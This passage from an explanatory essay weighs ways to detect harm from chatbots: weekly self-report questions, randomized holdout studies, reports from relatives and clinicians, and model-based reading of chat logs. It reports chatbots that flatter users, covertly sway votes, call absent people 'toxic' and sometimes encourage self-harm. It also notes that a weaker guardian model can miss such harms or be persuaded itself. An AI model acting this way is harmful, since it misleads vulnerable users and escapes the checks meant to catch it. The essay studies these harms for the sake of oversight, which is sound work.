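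| Time caps | May slow months of reinforcement | Almost none | May slow a spiral, but can cut off support | Depends on what replaces the chatbot |
| Slower, shorter replies | Some, if claims and evidence do the work | Some, including for accurate arguments | Unknown | Probably little |
| Barriers at the final act | Can prevent violence, not belief | None that keeps voting free and secret | Can prevent deaths, not thoughts | No act to block |
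| Disclosure of intent | Some, if the operator is honest | The most promising | Little, as there is often no intent to disclose | Little, for the same reason |

Disclosure is the best of these for Dev because it works within a twelve-minute chat and leaves him free to be persuaded. Election silence laws, the nearest thing to a barrier before a vote, take effect too late for most conversations. But disclosure would help only if someone had told the chatbot to favour a party. If the chatbot got the tax plans wrong by accident, there would be nothing to disclose.

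The most useful limit on radicalization may change over time. Shorter replies and disclosure target the claims that first make a conspiracy theory plausible. A cap on use, or a chatbot that doesn't retain earlier conversations, is better suited to the later months, when a user and a companion chatbot keep reinforcing the same suspicions. Neither approach would do much about a person who already believes the theory and came to the chatbot for encouragement.

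A cap on night-time use has the best case for reducing self-harm ideation, because it protects sleep directly and doesn't depend on any theory about persuasion. But it also restricts use when other help is hardest to find. A service could test the cap by randomly assigning consenting adults to different night-time limits and asking them every week how they slept and felt, with a human helpline available to all of them. Companies already run randomized tests of much smaller changes to their apps.

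## What can reveal the harm if usage signals cannot?

Evidence other than usage logs could show what a chatbot has done to someone. A guardian could ask Tom every week how much he trusts his friends. Researchers could compare thousands of voters like Dev with similar people who used a different chatbot. Relatives or doctors might notice that something is wrong and report it, and someone could read the conversation itself.

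### Asking the person

An app could ask its user the same few questions every week about how strongly and how confidently they hold certain beliefs, how they have been feeling, and how much they trust particular people. It could then compare the answers with that person's earlier baseline. Only the user has to cooperate. Nobody reads the conversation, so the answers are technically a content-blind signal, but they measure the belief or feeling itself rather than the hours of use that might have caused it. Earlier studies of suicidal thoughts and of gambling suggest that a few direct questions can be more informative than a lot of automatic recording.

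How well this works depends on how much a person's answers vary when nothing is wrong. Suppose Tom's trust in his friends averages 75 out of 100 over three months, with a standard deviation of 8 points from week to week. An app that flagged any score more than 16 points below his average would do so by chance in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. With ten such questions, it would raise a false flag about once a month. Averaging four weeks of answers would halve the random variation, so the app could flag a fall of 8 points, but it might detect the fall a month late.

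The choice of baseline matters too. If the app always compared Tom with his past three months, a steady fall of one point a week would keep him within about seven points of the baseline, so he could lose 40 points of trust without triggering an alert. A fixed baseline from before he started using the chatbot would catch this, but many people will have used one for years before anyone surveys them.

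A fall in the score still doesn't reveal its cause. The app could ask Tom what changed, and an answer such as "Sam lied to me about money" would be informative. But people don't always know what has influenced them, as the Hong Kong experiment on moral judgements suggested.

Some people will lie when asked. *Pediatric Suicide Attempt Non-Disclosure* examined more than 23,000 visits to a children's hospital that screened its patients for suicide risk. In 74 cases, a patient who had disclosed a suicide attempt at one visit denied it at a later one. Denials were more common when the patient had come in with a medical problem rather than a psychological one. Anyone who saw only the later answer would have believed it. Keeping earlier answers helps catch such denials, but it doesn't help with a person who has lied since the first week.

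Asking people directly can reveal thoughts they would otherwise keep to themselves. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* reports that 719 of 14,322 adults in a Dutch health survey said they had thought about suicide in the past year. Of those 719, 48% had not disclosed these thoughts, yet they reported them on the questionnaire. Lonely people were more likely to have kept quiet, while people in severe distress were less likely to. The survey couldn't count anyone who also hid the thoughts on the questionnaire.

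How honestly people answer probably depends on who will see the answers. Tom has little reason to lie to an app that keeps his answers on his phone, but someone who has come to think that political violence is justified has a strong reason to lie if the answers might reach the police. Weekly questions are therefore better suited to measuring mood and trust than radicalization. The questions could also show that Dev had switched parties, but a company that stored this would have a record of its users' political opinions, which is close to what the secret ballot is meant to prevent.

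Asking people a question may also change their answer. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2014 and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts after researchers asked about them. Questions about trust in friends might be different, because a man who has to rate his friends every Sunday may start keeping track of how they treat him. Researchers could measure this effect by randomly assigning some people to weekly questions and others to a single question at the end of the year.

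### Comparing groups

The experiments on voters relied on randomly assigned comparison groups. A company can create such a group among its own users with a random holdout, withholding a new model or feature from randomly chosen people. A survey panel, whose members have agreed to answer questions repeatedly, can then show whether the holdout group ends up with different opinions, moods or levels of trust than other users.

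The number of people needed depends mostly on the size of the effect:

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both groups' averages. Since d is squared, an effect half as large needs four times as many people.

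The experiment by Velez and colleagues provides two realistic effect sizes. For the single open conversation, d was 0.36, so a study would need 121 people in each group to detect the effect. For eight weeks of covert argument, d was 0.034, so a study would need about 13,600 people in each group, or 27,200 in total. Chen and colleagues recruited 19,145 people for their two experiments on political persuasion, which is a large number by academic standards but well short of that total.

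The comparison needs fewer people if it adjusts for their answers at the start. If those answers have a correlation of r with the answers at the end, the adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 − r². Political opinions are fairly stable, so r might be 0.8, which would reduce the required number from 13,600 to about 4,900. A well-funded research group could recruit that many people, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could do so easily.

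Even a study large enough to establish that covert argument has an effect couldn't identify anyone it had affected. If opinions follow a bell curve and one person is picked at random from each group, the person who had the covert chatbot will be further in its direction about 51% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After the open conversation, the figure would be about 60%. A person's final opinion would therefore be useless for detecting covert persuasion, with an AUC (the measure used for the gambling models) of 0.51. An average across 13,600 people can still reveal the effect, because the random differences between them largely cancel out while a small push in the same direction doesn't.

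The American election experiment shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot, but the conversations seldom changed how anyone planned to vote. Most of the shift was people warming slightly to a candidate they still intended to vote against.

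Shifts in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so researchers would also have to compare how spread out opinions were, or measure how each person's opinion changed.

Rare and serious harms are harder to detect. If a chatbot made 0.15% of its users much more depressed, by two standard deviations, and didn't affect anyone else, the average would move by only 0.003 standard deviations, and the formula gives a required sample of about 1.7 million people per group. Counting people in crisis works better than averaging everyone's mood. About 15,600 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling of the crisis rate from 0.15% to 0.3%. Detecting an increase of one tenth, from 0.15% to 0.165%, would take about 1.1 million per group, though among a billion users that increase would mean 150,000 more people in crisis.

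A holdout needs the provider's help, because only the provider can withhold a feature from a random set of its users. The provider also chooses what to measure and whether to publish, and it may not want to learn that its new model makes people trust their friends less. Researchers can avoid this dependence by recruiting an independent panel and assigning participants at random to different chatbots, as Velez and colleagues did. However, they can't control what participants use in their own time, and if they simply compare people who chose different chatbots, they will find only correlations.

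Findings from a panel in one country may be of little use in another. Akbulut and colleagues compared outcomes in India with those in Britain and the United States and found significant differences in 22 of the 24 comparisons. For example, Indian participants were more willing to sign or donate on public policy, but the conversations strengthened their existing beliefs less often.

Group comparisons work best for detecting changed votes, and they could also detect a general loss of trust if anyone asked people about it. They can't identify the individuals who need help. But if a company learns that its latest model makes users distrust their friends, it can change the model for everyone without finding out which users were affected.

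### Reports from users, relatives and clinicians

Online services already rely heavily on people to report problems. Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, surveyed staff responsible for 13 services, including WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger, in spring 2021. All 13 accepted reports of abuse. Nine scanned content automatically, and nine used metadata, meaning information about a message or account, such as its age, IP address or how many messages it sends per minute.

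The answers varied a great deal by type of abuse. The last three columns below show how many of the 13 respondents considered each method the most useful. Some didn't know or didn't answer.

| Type of abuse | Services using metadata to detect it (of 9) | Services with in-app reporting for it (of 12) | Content scanning | Metadata | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 9 | 11 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
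| Child sexual abuse images | 8 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Harassment | 5 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Terrorism | 5 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Self-harm | 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Self-harm is the survey category that most closely matches one of our four harms. Only one service used metadata against it, and nobody considered metadata the most useful method. Metadata did better against misinformation, probably because a campaign that runs hundreds of fake accounts leaves traces that one chatbot talking to one person doesn't. None of the survey's categories resembles Tom's loss of trust.

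The survey is small, and Pfefferkorn found most of the respondents through professional contacts. The survey didn't define usefulness, so respondents judged it for themselves. Reports can also be wrong. When Twitter let users in three countries report misinformation, only about 10% of the reports were actionable.

The bigger problem is that the survey covered services where people mostly talk to each other. Someone who gets a threatening message knows it's a threat and wants it to stop, and a worried friend may see a post about self-harm. A chatbot conversation usually has only one human in it. If the chatbot has persuaded him, he thinks it told him the truth, and he's more likely to recommend it to a friend than to report it. Moira would report the fraudster once her money had gone, but Dev and Tom may never realize they were harmed.

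Reports by relatives give some idea of what the affected person leaves out. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan et al., 2026) analyses 185 accounts that a support group, the Human Line Project, collected through its website. People describing harm to themselves submitted 95 of the accounts, and others, mostly relatives and partners of the person harmed, submitted the remaining 90. The two sets concern different people, so they aren't two views of the same events.

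Loss of insight, meaning the person no longer recognized that something was wrong with their thinking, appeared in 22% of first-hand accounts and 60% of second-hand ones. The gap for social isolation was wider, at 31% and 84%, but the form for relatives included a direct question about isolation, which may have raised the second figure. Relatives may also write in only about the most serious cases. Still, loss of insight very likely reduces self-reporting, because people who don't recognize a problem are unlikely to report it.

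Relatives miss other things, such as compulsive use of the chatbot, which appeared in 21% of first-hand accounts but only 4% of second-hand ones. Users said the chatbot had encouraged harm in 21% of their accounts, while relatives said so in 1% of theirs. Relatives had presumably not read the chats, so they could see that someone had stopped coming to dinner without knowing what the chatbot had said about the family.

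The accounts are unverified, and everyone who wrote in already believed that a chatbot had done harm, so they can't show how common such harm is or whether the chatbot caused it. They may still show when something went wrong. In most accounts that give a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and ChatGPT gained memory across chats. Morrin and colleagues point out that the cluster may only reflect growing use. Collecting reports continuously, as in the clinical surveillance they want, could show whether reports rise after each update.

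Clinicians know more than relatives about what to look for, but they may not ask. *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions* examined the records of Swedish patients who later died by suicide. Only 24% had any mention of suicidal thoughts or behaviour in their records from this type of care during their last two years, even counting passive wishes to be dead. About a third had seen a doctor in this type of care during their last month.

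Friends and family are often the first to hear that something is wrong. *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* (Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues, 2024) reports that 76% of a sample of 1,074 American adults who had ever had suicidal thoughts had told someone. That rate is higher than in the Dutch survey, perhaps because people had their whole lives to tell someone, not just the past year. Young people who disclose such thoughts prefer to tell friends and family over professionals, according to *Non-disclosing youth* (McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues, 2022). People who plan political attacks also often tell someone close to them. A simple way for friends and relatives to raise a concern could therefore help with both self-harm and violence, provided someone competent responds.

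It would do much less for Tom. His friends are best placed to notice that he has withdrawn, but he has stopped trusting them. If they reported his chatbot and he found out, he would probably take it as proof that he was right. For Dev, a report would be worse than useless. His brother might sincerely believe that only a machine could have talked him into voting for that party, but no company should accept reports about how someone was persuaded to vote.

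### Reading the conversation after all

Of these methods, only reading the conversations can show what the persuader did. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) classified chatbots' replies in logs of real conversations. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When they expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. A usage log would record all of these replies the same way.

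The largest study of this kind comes from Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for disempowerment, defined as having false beliefs about reality, making value judgements that aren't really one's own, or acting against one's own values. A transcript rarely shows a person's true values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user.

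The researchers used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to discard conversations with no obvious relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233 on a scale from none to severe. The system then grouped similar conversations and summarized each group, so the researchers could study common patterns without publishing anyone's chats.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Some conversations contained evidence of actual harm. In 0.048%, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted in a way that didn't reflect their values, often by sending a message Claude had written, which they later regretted. The researchers think the true rates are higher, because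 users don't always return to tell the chatbot what happened.

Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment was far more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%). When Claude risked distorting someone's view of reality, the most common subject was what another person thought or felt. In some conversations, it confidently described partners, parents or colleagues as "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. This is the best evidence that something like Tom's case happens regularly. But neither Claude nor the model that read the transcript had a way to check whether the absent person deserved the description.

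In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average only when there were signs that the user had acted against their values or made a judgement that wasn't their own, and those signs often included regret. A company that looked for harm in complaints would therefore miss users who were still convinced and hadn't noticed the harm.

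Sharma and colleagues checked the models that did the reading against a human reader on 50 conversations, each rated on seven scales. Opus gave the same rating as the human 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The small model had also wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Some mistakes were rather basic. For example, one scale meant to find users who treated Claude as their master also picked up users who made Claude call them master.

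Those figures don't show how accurate the rate for severe cases is. The 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that Opus read. If Opus wrongly rated one in 200 of the conversations it read as severe, nearly half of the reported cases would be mistakes, and a check on 50 conversations can't rule that out. The researchers say their results give a broad picture, not precise estimates. The comparison between relationships and software is probably more reliable, because an error rate that small couldn't produce a gap of seven percentage points.

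OpenAI hasn't published comparable error rates for its detection of distress in ChatGPT. It did report that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time about whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were good. No system can score much better than that if the experts who define the right answer disagree on about a quarter of cases. OpenAI also admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards had let through some content they should have blocked, usually because the classifier rated it as less serious than it was.

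Test results can overstate how accurate an academic classifier would be at detecting a rare harm. *AI Psychosis* (2026) trained a classifier on Reddit posts to recognize delusion-related language. On posts it hadn't seen before, it found 88% of the delusion-related ones, and 94% of its flags were correct. The 94% wouldn't hold for a rare harm, because delusion-related posts made up a large part of that test. Each post's label was also based on the forum where it appeared, and human readers who checked 100 of the posts agreed with the labels only 80% of the time.

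Reading conversations still reveals more than a usage log can, and it can help with each of the four harms. It works best for self-harm, because people often say outright that they want to die. It can also reveal that a chatbot has endorsed a violent plan or invented a scandal about a candidate. Tom's case is harder, but Akbulut and colleagues found that users' beliefs tended to change more when a chatbot maligned other people or made users doubt their surroundings. Appeals to fear and guilt showed no such link. A reader could therefore look for attacks on Tom's friends, since that tactic may work. The findings are exploratory correlations, however, and come from conversations about public policy rather than about anyone's friends.

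A weak guardian may itself be persuaded. Sharma and colleagues mostly avoided this problem because they used Opus to judge conversations that users had mainly had with smaller Claude models. Opus also read the conversations afterwards, when the persuader could no longer reply. Anthropic can use its best model to check the others, but a small model on Tom's phone would be weaker than the persuader it was checking. Even a strong guardian may miss the same problems as a persuader from the same company. If both models have learned to agree with whatever a user says about his friends, the guardian may not notice the harm.

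The loss of privacy is objectionable in principle, and it can also make harm harder to detect. If people learn that a flagged message may lead to a phone call or a visit, some will stop confiding in the chatbot. The company would then record fewer signs of crisis and might even conclude that its users were feeling better.

### Reading less

A guardian can limit what it reads and what it keeps. A small classifier could label each conversation by topic and pass on only the label. Software accounts for about 40% of Claude's conversations but very little of the risk, so skipping it would spare many harmless chats from closer reading. But a label such as "self-harm" or "immigration" is itself sensitive, and it doesn't show which side the chatbot took.

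A guardian could protect some of the user's privacy by scoring only the tone of the chatbot's replies, checking for flattery or for hostility towards people the user knows, without reading the user's messages. The replies can still reveal what the user wrote, though, because chatbots often repeat it. Researchers can measure a general tendency such as warmth or sycophancy without reading any real conversations. They can send the chatbot invented problems and score its replies, as Kirk and colleagues did when they compared the warmth of 100 models. That wouldn't show what happened to Tom, but it could show that his chatbot usually takes the user's side.

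OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later chats. OpenAI says it keeps the notes only for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. In OpenAI's own tests of difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

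In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistake in a note about someone's suicidal thoughts could affect how ChatGPT treats that person for as long as the note lasts. The scores also don't cover people for whom the system should have written a note and didn't. The notes cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would not help Dev or Tom.

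Another compromise is to read only after a usage signal. In several of the services in Pfefferkorn's survey, suspicious metadata already prompted a human moderator to look. The earlier example can show what this might achieve with chatbots. It had a million users, 1,500 of them harmed, and a usage alarm with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Suppose a reader is added that, among the people whose chats it reads, catches 88% of the harmed and wrongly flags 5% of the unharmed, and that the two systems make unrelated mistakes.

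| Design | People whose chats it reads | People flagged | Share of flags that are right | Harmed people missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage alarm only | 0 | 101,050 | 1.2% | 300 |
| Read everyone's chats | 1,000,000 | 51,245 | 2.6% | 180 |
| Read only after the usage alarm | 101,050 | 6,049 | 17% | 444 |

Combining the usage alarm with the reader leaves about 90% of users' chats unread and makes the flags much more reliable. At ten minutes per call, phoning everyone flagged would take about 1,000 hours, compared with 16,800 for the usage alarm alone. However, the combination misses 264 more people than reading everyone's chats would. The gain would be smaller if the alarm and the reader tended to be wrong about the same people, such as novelists who write dark fiction all night.

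This works only if the usage alarm is better than chance. It might be for someone whose crisis keeps them awake, but it would flag people like Dev no more often than anyone else. Nine in ten of them would never reach the reader, however good the reader was. A company could do just as well for them by reading a random 10% of conversations, which would also give it a fair estimate of how often its chatbot makes up scandals.
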